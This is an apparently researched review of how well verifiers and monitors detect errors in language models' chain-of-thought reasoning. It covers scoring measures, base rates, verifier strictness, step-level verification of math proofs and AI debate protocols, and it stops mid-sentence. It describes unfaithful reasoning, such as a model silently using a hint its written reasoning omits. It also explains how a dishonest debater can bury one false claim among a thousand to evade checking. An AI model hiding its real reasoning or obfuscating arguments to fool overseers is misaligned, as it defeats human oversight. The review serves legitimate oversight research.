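# How well errors in language model reasoning are detected across task domains

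## What it means to detect an error in a model's reasoning

Large language models often work through a hard question in writing before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It can run from a few lines of arithmetic to many pages, and any line may be wrong. Error detection means reading the chain of thought and finding the mistakes.

The checker may be a person or another model. The generator is the model that wrote the reasoning, and a verifier is a model that judges whether the reasoning is sound. A monitor is a verifier that automatically checks a system's reasoning or actions while the system is in use. Some verifiers are general-purpose models prompted to check the reasoning. Others are specially trained, such as process reward models, which learn to score each step of a solution for correctness.

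To test a checker, researchers need reasoning whose errors they already know. They can collect natural errors, which a model or a person made while doing a task, and ask experts to mark them. Or they can plant errors in sound text, so that they know the place and kind of each one.

### Verdict, location and explanation

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates chain of thought with a school problem, finding the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose two shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. Suppose a model answers as follows.

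1. The perimeter is the sum of all three sides.
2. Two sides are 5 cm and 12 cm, so the longest side is missing.
3. By Pythagoras's theorem, c² = 5² + 12² = 25 + 144 = 169.
4. So c = √169 = 16 cm.
5. The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 16 = 33 cm.

The mistake is in step 4. The simplest output a checker can give is a verdict, which here is that the solution is flawed. Localisation is harder and requires naming the step where the first error occurs. The fullest response also explains that the square root of 169 is 13, so the perimeter should be 30 cm. A checker can get the verdict right without the rest. If it marks step 1 as wrong and step 4 as correct, it has correctly called the solution flawed but missed the actual error.

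Localisation usually means finding the first error, because it is unclear whether later steps that depend on it also count as errors. A later step may, for example, add correctly but use a wrong number from an earlier step. For this reason, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked the annotators of *ProcessBench*, a widely used set of mathematical solutions with expert labels, to identify the earliest wrong step. Their guidelines covered wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and omissions. An omission could be a missing condition or justification on which the solution depends, so a step can be wrong even if every statement in it is true.

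Papers differ in what they count as "detection". *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) counts a flawed solution as detected when the verifier calls it incorrect, wherever the verifier places the fault. Zheng and colleagues give credit only when the verifier identifies the exact step that contains the error. The second rule will often give a lower detection rate than the first on the same set of verdicts, and never a higher one.

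Explanations are harder to score because scoring them requires deciding whether the stated reason matches the real fault. Researchers often use an LLM judge for this, a language model that scores another system's output. Some test designs make the comparison easy. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), verifiers audited restaurant recommendations, some of which broke exactly one of the customer's stated requirements. In 98.1% of the correct rejections, the verifier named the requirement that the recommendation had broken.

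### Wrong answers and wrong reasoning

In the triangle example the wrong step leads to a wrong answer, but this doesn't always happen. Barez and colleagues describe a version in which step 4 is wrong but the final answer is right. The model calculates the longest side as 16, then adds 13 to the other two sides without comment and reports the correct perimeter of 30 cm.

*GRACE* (2026), a test set with a label for every step, shows two ways a model reasoning about a given text can reach the expected answer despite a faulty step. In one, the model ignores the text at some step and relies on general knowledge that happens to agree with the expected answer. In the other, it makes a bad step, partly recognises the problem and adjusts its conclusion without correcting the earlier mistake. Checking only the final answer would miss both cases.

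The reverse case, a wrong answer with no wrong step, is rare. Zheng and colleagues found it in fewer than 1% of their solutions and discarded those.

This affects how results should be read, because many studies label a solution by its final answer, which is far cheaper than paying experts to read every line. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), for example, treats a response as correct when its final answer matches the reference. If a verifier rejects the solution with the silent jump from 16 to 13, the rejection counts as a false alarm under answer labels but as a detected error under step labels. Zheng and colleagues found flawed steps behind correct answers most often on hard problems, so the two kinds of label differ most there.

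### Errors and unfaithful reasoning

A chain of thought can also be unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues consider an explanation faithful if it identifies the factors that caused the output and correctly describes how they worked together, even if it does not record every internal computation.

Faithfulness and correctness are separate properties. A model that computed √169 as 16, and used that number, has given a faithful account of bad reasoning if it reports those steps. Barez and colleagues note that a model can itself reason incorrectly, so a faithful chain does not strictly require sound logic. *RFEval* (2026) calls such cases "faithfully wrong". It gave models a passage of reasoning that argued for an incorrect position, so a model that stuck to the passage reached an incorrect answer. After controlling for the model and the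 task, *RFEval* found no detectable relation between accuracy and faithfulness.

The opposite case is sound reasoning text that omits what led the model to its answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) describes a small Llama model that got a multiple-choice problem wrong. When the prompt included a hint towards the right option, the model produced a coherent derivation of that option and never mentioned the hint. The text contains no errors, so a checker looking for errors should pass it, but one looking for unfaithfulness should flag it, even though the text contains no sign of the hint.

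The same study also sorted 1,303 chains of thought from an existing test set by whether the answer was correct and how human annotators had labeled the chain's faithfulness. Every combination was common.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |

Unfaithful reasoning was more common with wrong answers (45%) than with right ones (14%). However, annotators cannot observe a model's computation, so their labels are partly judgements about how the text reads.

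Silent correction belongs to both categories. The line containing 16 is a mathematical error, and the model cannot have reached 30 by the steps it wrote. It is unclear how often this happens. Barez and colleagues describe it as frequent in multi-step mathematics, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a search that found no evidence of it except in cases where the question was probably in the model's training data.

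The term "faithful" is somewhat confusing. *GRACE* calls a step "faithful" if the supplied text supports it, so an unfaithful step there is an error in the ordinary sense.

### Scores for a checker

Two rates describe most of the performance of a checker that gives verdicts. The detection rate is the share of flawed items it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items it flags. Neither means much alone, since a checker that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Other common measures combine the two rates or include the base rate, the share of all items that are flawed.

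| Measure | How to compute it | Changes with the base rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | flawed items flagged ÷ all flawed items | No |
| False-alarm rate | sound items flagged ÷ all sound items | No |
| Precision | flawed items flagged ÷ all items flagged | Yes |
| Accuracy | correct verdicts ÷ all items | Yes |
| Balanced accuracy | average of the detection rate and (1 − false-alarm rate) | No |
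| ProcessBench-style F1 | harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound solutions | No |

The entries marked "No" apply only if the items stay equally hard. A new batch with subtler errors will lower the detection rate whatever the base rate is.

F1 is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions, a, and its accuracy on sound ones, b. It equals 2ab/(a + b) and stays close to the smaller of the two. A verifier that scores 0.9 on flawed solutions and 0.3 on sound ones has an ordinary average of 0.6 but an F1 of 0.45. Zheng and colleagues chose F1 to penalise both verifiers that find fault everywhere and verifiers that cannot find errors. They credit a verifier on a flawed solution only if it identifies the exact step containing the error. Later work, such as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), computes the score the same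 way.

This F1 differs from the standard F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. If half the solutions in a set are flawed, a verifier that flags every solution has a precision of 0.5 and a detection rate of 1, which gives a standard F1 of 0.67. Its ProcessBench-style F1 is 0 because it gets every sound solution wrong. *MPBench* (2025), a test set that includes images, instead uses a weighted sum of an F1 and a "negative F1".

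The choice of measure can decide which checker looks better. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two LLM judges on 1,000 items, of which 8.3% are violations. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the acceptable items. Judge B catches 57% and wrongly flags 8%. B scores higher on accuracy and textbook F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy, by 0.81 to 0.75. Collot and colleagues argue persuasively for using balanced accuracy to compare how often different models misbehave. Someone who must investigate every flag by hand might reasonably prefer B because it raises fewer false flags.

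Papers also differ in which class they call "positive". In *Variation in Verification*, the true positive rate is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, while Chen and colleagues treat rejection as the positive outcome. A true positive rate of 0.95 therefore means a false-alarm rate of 5% in the first paper and a detection rate of 95% in the second.

"False-positive rate" can also be misleading. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) defines it as the share of a system's flags on clean papers that a panel judged clearly false, so the denominator is the number of flags, not the number of sound items. With a more structured prompt, GPT-5.5's false flags fell from 12 to 9, but its false-positive rate rose from 9% to 13% because its total flags fell from 131 to 69.

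All of these figures are calculated as if the labels were correct, but labels can be wrong or debatable. Mazaheri and Mazaheri read 50 false alarms from one verifier. The verifier was mistaken in 41, had applied a stricter but defensible standard in 8, and in the remaining one the original label looked wrong.

### Why the base rate matters

Suppose a verifier with a detection rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 checks 1,000 solutions, half of them flawed. It catches 400 of the 500 flawed solutions and wrongly flags 50 of the 500 sound ones, so 400 of its 450 flags (89%) are correct.

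Now suppose that only 5% are flawed. The same verifier catches 40 of the 50 flawed solutions and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 sound ones. Of its 135 flags, 40 are right, or about 30%. The verifier has not changed, but most of its flags are now mistaken. With base rate p, detection rate D and false-alarm rate F, the general formula is

precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

The number of flagged solutions is also a poor estimate of the number with errors. In the second case, the verifier flags 13.5% of solutions, nearly three times the share that contain errors.

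Test sets often contain about as many flawed items as sound ones, which makes efficient use of expensive labels, but errors may be much rarer in real use. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests tools that look for invented or garbled references in scientific papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 48% of the bad references and 5% of the good ones. At those rates, about 92% of its flags are right on the test set, where 54% of the entries were bad. At a base rate of 2%, which the authors consider realistic for a conference, only about 16% are right, and that was the best result of any independent tool they tested. The same arithmetic applies to checking an argument, though that is harder than checking references.

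### Sensitivity and strictness

A verifier's results can change because of a change in its sensitivity (its ability to tell flawed solutions from sound ones) or its strictness (how readily it flags solutions). For example, a verifier might give each solution an internal suspicion score and flag those above a cut-off. Sensitivity is then how far apart the scores of flawed and sound solutions lie, and strictness is where the cut-off sits. Lowering the cut-off catches more errors but also rejects more sound solutions, without making the verifier better at telling the two apart.

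Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how observers pick out faint signals, provides a measure of each:

d′ = z(D) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(D) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A larger d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a stricter checker. "Sensitivity" has this meaning only in signal detection work; in medicine and machine learning it usually means the detection rate.

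The restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that accuracy can fall when verifiers become stricter, even if they distinguish good recommendations from bad about as well as before. Five verifiers judged recommendations that sometimes came with an account of how carefully the assistant had checked its work. The researchers varied the detail of that account and kept the recommendation and the evidence fixed. With no account, the verifiers wrongly rejected 39% of the good recommendations. With a detailed account, they rejected 60%, and their accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70. They still caught practically every bad recommendation, and their sensitivity (d′) rose from 2.42 to 2.66. Estimates of d′ are imprecise when detection is this close to 100%, so the result is better evidence against a large loss of sensitivity than for a small gain.

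Verifiers can also become more lenient. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that verifiers raised fewer false alarms after they had checked and repaired an unrelated solution in the same conversation. For one model, the false-alarm rate fell by 6.5 percentage points and the detection rate by 1.2. Across three models and five wordings of the instructions, verifiers consistently became more lenient but did not reliably get better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The drop in false alarms, viewed alone, would have looked like an improvement.

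In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adjusted a verifier's strictness without retraining it, by altering its internal activations as it worked. Making the verifier stricter on every solution exposed more errors but also led it to reject more sound solutions, and making it more lenient had the opposite effects. A difference in detection rate between two subjects may therefore reflect how readily the verifier flags solutions in each one, and only the false-alarm rates can show whether it does.

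### What counts as a domain

In this field, a domain is a subject or type of task, such as olympiad proofs, surgery questions or Python programs. The word has never had a firm definition. Writing about language processing in general, Plank (2016) called it overloaded in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, and observed that researchers typically use it for any body of text with a coherent topic or genre, categories that are not sharply defined either. A later survey, *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (2020), adds style and register to the word's possible meanings and prefers the term "variety". For *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024), three annotators labelled each of about 9,100 sentences by genre and topic, and the study found little consensus.

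In research on verifiers, domains can differ in more than subject. *Variation in Verification* divides its problems into mathematics, knowledge and natural language reasoning. It places college-level science questions under knowledge, but graduate-level science questions under natural language reasoning, along with logic puzzles and short passages for analysis. The division depends more on the kind of thinking a question is supposed to require than on its subject. The mathematics problems also differ in format, since the other two groups consist largely of multiple-choice questions, where a model can pick the right option by luck. When a verifier does better in one domain than in another, the subject is therefore only one of several possible causes.

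## Why errors may be easier to find in some tasks than in others

Theories of why detection rates should differ between domains often start from the observation that checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of sudoku, where solving a puzzle means trying many candidates but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute or two.

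### Solving and checking

Factoring is the standard example from mathematics of a task whose answers are easy to check. Weis (2026) used Anthropic's model Claude to factor a 270-digit challenge number and published the two prime factors in *RSA-896* in September 2026. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year). An ordinary computer can multiply the two factors in well under a second, and this check exposes a wrong answer whatever reasoning produced it.

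Suppose that a model advises a patient who once had a blood clot to stop taking a blood thinner, because the risk of bleeding now outweighs the risk of another clot. No quick test can show whether this advice is right. Even the outcome may not settle it, since the patient could have a clot after reasonable advice or avoid one by luck after bad advice. A doctor who checks the advice has to weigh the same risks, which is about as much work as giving it.

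Wei recognises that checking an answer can take as much work as producing it, or more. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet takes years even though proposing it takes one sentence.

The claim that checking is easier than solving assumes that people agree on what a good answer is, that a fast test exists, and that the test closely tracks the quality of the answer. Sometimes someone has to prepare the test in advance, as with an answer key or a set of software tests, and sometimes the solver has to supply it. *Variation in Verification*, by Zhou and colleagues, mentions dual certificates, which are extra numbers that prove, for some optimisation problems, that no better solution exists. The paper's experiments cover only questions with objective answers.

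A fast test may also miss some errors. Wei's examples include a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build but which any layperson can quickly check. A layperson will notice a page that fails to load, but not a security flaw. Testing the answer also doesn't locate a mistake in the reasoning. If the two factors multiply to the wrong number, the multiplication doesn't show which step of the search went wrong.

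Some good judgements are also hard to put into words. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model predicting the most likely next word in a document. The model may pick the right word without being able to state all the patterns behind the choice, while another word would be easier to defend. In tasks like this, a checker who relies on the written reasoning is likely to reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones with better arguments.

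### What a checker needs in order to see an error

Errors also differ in what a checker needs besides the text. The examples below are invented.

| What the checker needs | Example |
|---|---|
| The text alone | Law: a summary of a lease says that the tenant may leave with 30 days' notice, and later that the tenant cannot leave early. |
| A recalculation | Finance: a report describes growth from $40 million to $46 million as 12%. It is 15%. |
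| An outside source | Medicine: a treatment plan assumes that a drug's label permits its use in severe kidney disease. The label forbids it. |
| Knowledge of what is missing | Programming: an argument that a function returns the average of any list never considers an empty list, which makes the function divide by zero. |
| An agreed convention | Ecology: an analysis drops three extreme measurements. Some ecologists accept a statistical cut-off, and others want a physical reason for each exclusion. |

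The contradiction in the lease should be the easiest to find, because every checker already has both statements. People should find it less often when many pages separate the statements, since they have to remember the first when they reach the second. Distance should affect a model less if it has the whole document in its input.

A miscalculated growth figure can look as plausible as a correct one. A human reader will notice the error only by doing the division, so the number of errors readers catch should depend on how many figures they recompute. A program that recomputes every figure should catch nearly all errors of this kind. A language model without a calculator should catch them about as reliably as it can do the arithmetic.

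Some errors in a treatment plan can be found only by someone who knows what the drug's label permits. Doctors and models without the label have to rely on memory, so they should do well on common drugs and badly on obscure ones or ones whose labels changed recently. Giving them the label should help more than replacing them with a more capable checker. The same applies to checking whether a citation misreports the paper it cites.

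In the programming example, every sentence in the argument may be true even though the argument omits the case of an empty list. To notice the omission, a checker has to know what a complete argument would include, and human readers often overlook omissions. Both people and models should therefore detect few errors of this kind unless they work from a list of cases to consider. In software, though, running the function on an empty list exposes the fault without anyone reading the argument.

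In the ecology example, the detection rate partly measures whether the checker and the person who labelled the data follow the same convention. Some of the false alarms that Mazaheri and Mazaheri read came from a difference in conventions. A more capable checker would not remove such disagreements, but stating the convention in the instructions might.

The mix of errors probably differs between domains. Recchia and colleagues write that mathematical reasoning normally follows clear steps and that its errors are relatively unambiguous. They ask whether models trained to check such steps will also find errors in medicine, law or biology. Medical and legal errors seem more likely than mathematical ones to depend on sources and conventions. If so, a gap in detection rates between mathematics and medicine may come from the mix of errors in each test set, and rates could differ just as much between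 two medical test sets.

A monitor with all the relevant material can still miss a problem, either because it misjudges what the reasoning will lead the model to do or because it could not recognise the problem in the finished output. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) formalise this distinction in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*.

### Length

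Suppose that a verifier judges each step separately and rejects a solution if any step fails. If it wrongly flags a sound step with probability f, and its judgements are independent, it will wrongly flag a sound solution of n steps with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A verifier that rejects a solution when it flags any step will reject many sound solutions if they are long. If it wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, independently of one another, it would reject 18% of sound solutions with 10 steps, 64% of those with 50 and 98% of those with 200.

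Length affects flawed solutions too. Suppose that the 25th of 50 steps is wrong and that the verifier catches a wrong step 80% of the time. It will reject the solution 93% of the time, partly because of false alarms on other steps. But it will name step 25 as the first error only 49% of the time, because it often flags an earlier, sound step. So as solutions get longer, the verifier can reject more of the flawed ones while correctly locating the first error less often.

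The verifier could be more lenient. To wrongly flag only 5% of sound 50-step solutions, it could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of sound steps. In the bell-curve model of signal detection theory, with sensitivity (d′) unchanged, its chance of catching the wrong step would drop from 80% to about 43%.

A verifier's judgements of the steps in a solution are unlikely to be independent. A verifier that tends to flag terse algebra, for example, may flag many steps in one solution and none in another, so its false alarms cluster in fewer solutions. Suppose that it wrongly flags 0.5% of steps in nine solutions out of ten and 15.5% in the tenth. The average is still 2%, but the verifier rejects about 30% of sound 50-step solutions, compared with 64% if its judgements were independent. If its judgements within a solution were perfectly correlated, it would reject 2% of sound solutions of any length.

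Running a verifier several times helps less when its mistakes are correlated across runs. If three runs made independent mistakes, requiring two of them to flag the same step would cut the false alarm rate on 50-step solutions from 64% to about 6% and raise detection of a wrong step from 80% to 90%. If all three runs made the same mistakes, the extra runs would change nothing. A verifier that lacks the information on a drug label, for example, will probably miss the same error every time.

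### Long arguments with hidden flaws

These calculations assume that a checker will probably recognise a wrong step when it reaches one. Research on AI debate has looked at arguments in which it is hard even to find the right step to examine. In a debate, two models argue about an answer, and each picks out parts of the other's case to dispute until the remaining disagreement is simple enough for a human to judge.

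*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on trials of this method with human debaters and physics problems. Debaters defending a wrong answer could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

In a formal logic puzzle, a debater can make an error hard to find by splitting a false conclusion F into many claims. The debater picks a claim A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater then splits each assertion in two, using a variant of the same trick that turns a true claim into two true ones and a false claim into one true and one false. After ten rounds, counting the first, there are 1,024 claims. Only one is false, and even the debater does not know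 which. Each claim is 99.9% likely to be true, and someone who checks 50 of them at random has about a 5% chance of finding the false one.

A long, honest argument for a true conclusion looks almost the same to a judge as a dishonest argument, because every step the judge checks in the honest one will be right, and so will nearly every step in the dishonest one. The honest debater's opponent can always insist that there must be an error somewhere. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

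As another example, suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and asserts that each range contains no actual factor. As Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a quick test can show both debaters that the number is not prime, so they know that one of the assertions is false. Finding out which one would require factoring the number. Conventional computers still cannot factor RSA-2048, the number that Barnes and Christiano use, as Ivezic notes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). It is therefore easy to check a proposed factor but hard to check a claim that a range contains none.

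Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain why a flaw in it would be hard to find. They consider their physics arguments more realistic, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in those arguments, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

One mistake in a long chain of thought can be as hard to find by spot checks as a flaw hidden by a dishonest debater, even though the mistake is usually not deliberate. The checker may also have a harder task than the honest debater, who knows that the conclusion is wrong.

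### Fragile and robust arguments

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify an argument only if the argument is short enough to search for errors or robust enough to hold despite a few. Researchers have since proposed rules for debate, called protocols, that build on each of these conditions.

Doubly-efficient debate, from 2024, requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater can then win without vastly more computing power than the opponent. But this works only if the full argument is short enough to write down.

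Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced the following year, avoids this by giving the two models different roles. The prover breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the estimator gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks one claim to pursue and states whether the estimate is too high or too low. If the prover is right, its reward depends on how far off the estimate was. This repeats with smaller and smaller claims, and a human judges the last one. If one claim in ten is false and neither model can identify which, the estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover will then gain very little, because it cannot point to an estimate that is far off.

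Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, beat a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computing. For an honest prover to win, two assumptions have to hold. The prover must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and the argument must be stable. Stability means that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being changed, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the authors later found and fixed the mistake.)

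Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, illustrate stability with the claim that most papers in a field support some assumption. Suppose a debater says that 66 of 99 papers support it. If most papers actually don't, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong or misreported, and checking ten of the 66 at random will find at least one of them about 96% of the time. If the debater instead says that 50 of 99 support it, a single bad paper could overturn the result, and ten checks would find that paper only 20% of the time. ρ is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. For a proof in which every step has to be right, ρ equals the number of steps.

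In Li and colleagues' protocol, the second debater can win at once by showing that the argument is too fragile. Otherwise it picks a claim to pursue at random, with a probability based on how much the conclusion depends on that claim, so it does not need to know which claims are false. If the argument has d levels, each run exposes a false answer with probability at least 1 in ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, where each claim splits into 99 at the next level, that probability is at least 1 in 64, even though the bottom level has 970,299 claims. This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it learns about human judgement only by asking for verdicts.

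Both protocols reject fragile arguments, whether true or false, because they cannot tell them apart. Both also assume that the human judges the last small claim correctly, which is much more reasonable for arithmetic than for the advice about the blood thinner. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect arguments to be stable in empirical science and law, where many pieces of evidence support a conclusion. If they are right, a medical conclusion may survive a missed error better than a mathematical one, even though a single step may be easier to check in mathematics. But the results for both protocols are theorems, and they do not establish how often real arguments are stable.

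### Predictions that experiments could test

- If what a checker needs matters more than the subject, detection rates should differ more between contradictions and omissions within medicine than between medicine and law for the same kind of error. The opposite result would count against classifying errors this way.
- A calculator should mainly improve detection of wrong calculations, and access to sources should mainly improve detection of wrong facts. If either helps equally with every kind of error, the checker may simply have become stricter, and its false-alarm rate should show this.
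- False alarms should increase with the number of steps, and the gap between giving the right verdict and naming the right step should widen. If false alarms stay flat, judgements within a solution are strongly correlated or the verifier is not really working step by step.
- A model's ability to solve a problem should closely predict its ability to check an answer where checking means redoing the work, and predict it less well where there is a quick test.
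- Spot checks should expose false conclusions faster in reviews of many independent studies than in proofs of similar length.
- Natural errors in mathematics and code may be harder to find than planted ones. Wei argues that models are easiest to train on tasks with quick, reliable tests, and such training may already have removed the obvious mistakes. The difference between natural and planted errors should then be smaller in medicine and law. This could even make natural errors harder to find in mathematics than in medicine, although mathematics is easier to check.

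## Errors in mathematical solutions and proofs

Researchers have tested error detection in mathematics more than in any other domain. Competitions supply thousands of problems with reference solutions, written solutions divide naturally into steps, and experts can usually agree on whether a step follows. Computer programs can verify some proofs conclusively. Detection rates in mathematics may therefore be higher than in law or medicine, where checkers have fewer of these advantages.

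The advantages weaken as the mathematics gets harder. Research proofs cite outside results and rely on unstated conventions, and experts often disagree about how much a gap in a proof matters.

### School problems and olympiad problems

Much of the early work used ProcessBench, an expert-labelled test set by Zheng and colleagues. It has 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad questions. In early 2025 Song, Su and colleagues added PRMBench, with 6,216 problems and about 83,000 labelled steps. They planted the errors, so they could test faults such as circular reasoning and missing conditions separately.

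Later that year, Pandit, Xu and colleagues released a harder test, *Hard2Verify*. It contains 200 proofs that frontier models wrote for 80 problems from recent competitions, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, a North American university contest. Annotators labelled all 1,860 steps.

Zhou and colleagues ran several open models on both ProcessBench and Hard2Verify in their study of verifier strictness. Performance can fall quickly, as it did for Llama 3.3 70B, a general-purpose model.

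| Problems | Flawed solutions whose first error the model located | Sound solutions it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench: grade school | 69% | 3% |
| ProcessBench: high-school competitions | 46% | 6% |
| ProcessBench: olympiads (OlympiadBench) | 33% | 7% |
| ProcessBench: olympiads (Omni-MATH) | 29% | 12% |
| Hard2Verify | 4% | 12% |

One large open model had a ProcessBench-style F1 of 58.6 on ProcessBench and 8.4 on Hard2Verify, on a scale of 0 to 100. Another, Qwen2.5-72B, fell from 59.7 to 17.7. Hard2Verify's harder problems may explain these drops, but stronger models also wrote its proofs and may have made subtler mistakes.

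Difficulty affects verifiers differently. Qwen3-8B, a newer model about a ninth of the size of Llama 3.3 70B, located the first error in 54% to 58% of flawed solutions at every level of ProcessBench, but its false-alarm rate rose from 4% on grade-school problems to 27% on the hardest. On Hard2Verify it located only 13% of first errors, even when allowed to reason at length before answering.

Some of the missed errors were simple. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, when the answer is x + 59. Qwen3-8B paraphrased this step and accepted it without redoing the calculation. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in many of the failures they read. When they made the model stricter, it recalculated the expression and found the error.

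Zhou and colleagues obtained their best score on Hard2Verify, 51.1, with FARE-20B, a model trained specifically to evaluate answers, by adjusting its strictness for each solution. It located 37% of the first errors and wrongly flagged 19% of the sound proofs. All the verifiers they tested are open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

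### Checking a proof in pieces

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) report in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* that a stronger verifier, GPT-5.4 mini, found about 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify.

This is much higher than the figures from Zhou and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Zhou and colleagues gave credit only for naming the first error. Barkallah and colleagues ran the verifier eight times and counted a step as flagged if any run flagged it. They also counted every wrong step, including those that Hard2Verify labels wrong because they depend on an earlier error, so a verifier that finds one early mistake can get credit for many later steps.

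Barkallah and colleagues also tried to make the proofs easier to check by having a model rewrite each proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module cites are correct. Finally, it reviews the reported problems, discards the trivial ones and matches the rest to steps in the original proof.

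In one olympiad solution, for example, an early result showed that a set S cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma misused this result to conclude that all nonzero numbers in S have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition and not the second. In the rewritten proof, the early result appeared next to the argument that misused it, and the verifier caught the mistake.

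On Hard2Verify, the method found about as many wrong steps as asking the same model to check the original proof directly, but after eight runs it flagged 28% fewer sound steps per proof. When judging whole proofs, it had a higher detection rate than the direct check, but its precision was not consistently better.

Dividing the work into small pieces was not enough to produce these gains. When the researchers had the model judge each original step in a separate call, with the full solution in view, it flagged steps less often. It needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to match the detection rate of one direct check. Judging each step without the rest of the solution did worse still. Without the final review, the method also performed worse than the direct check. Many of the problems reported for single modules apparently were minor or came from the rewriting.

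### Errors in research mathematics

To test verifiers on research papers, Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics preprints whose authors had later announced a correction. The papers contain 109 known errors that occurred naturally and that the authors missed before posting. Some were miscalculations that left the main result unchanged. In one paper, a mistake in a lemma left the author unsure whether the main result was true.

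Even after eight runs, GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of these errors, whether it checked the paper directly or in modules. It also raised several other objections per paper. The false-alarm rate is unknown because some of those objections may identify real errors that the authors never disclosed.

First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research, provides better labels because expert referees read each proof and explained what was wrong with it. Barkallah and colleagues selected 16 proofs on which the referees agreed. Of these, 13 were flawed, with 24 distinct errors in total, and 3 were sound. They gave a verifier credit only if its explanation matched the referees'.

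With a stronger model, GPT-5.5, the direct check found 54% of the errors at a precision of 0.76, while the modular method found 66% at a precision of 0.77. Further runs raised the modular method's detection rate to 71% but hardly changed the direct check's, which suggests that the direct check missed the same errors each time. The sample is small, and an LLM judge decided which explanations matched.

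*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) used 21 proofs, most of them from First Proof. A model that was simply told to check the proof caught 8 of the 10 flawed ones. The two it missed contained false claims about unfamiliar mathematics, presented in a careful, orderly way.

Sun then had the model write out each step in more detail and state where every fact came from. The model then rejected all 10 flawed proofs but failed to verify 3 of the 11 sound ones. One of these 3 proofs assumed that a certain group was linear, meaning roughly that matrices can represent it. Specialists in that area take this for granted, but it does not follow from the general definition, and the model did not accept it. The model was arguably right by the general definition, but the verdict depends on a convention of the field that the text never states, as with the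 dropped measurements in the ecology example.

### How closely models match expert graders

Olympiad graders score a proof from 0 to 7 points instead of only accepting or rejecting it, so a model that grades well has to find the errors and judge how serious they are.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Trojan-Bench, a set of 48 candidate solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The researchers chose a target grade for each candidate, then planted enough errors in the reference solution to bring its score down to that grade under the marking schemes of MathArena, a project that tests models on competition problems. A few candidates have no planted error. Logical gaps were the most common error (27), followed by misapplied theorems (18), conceptual errors (12), computational slips (8) and incomplete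 justifications (6).

The main measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa, written κ. It compares how far apart two graders' marks are with how far apart they would be by chance:

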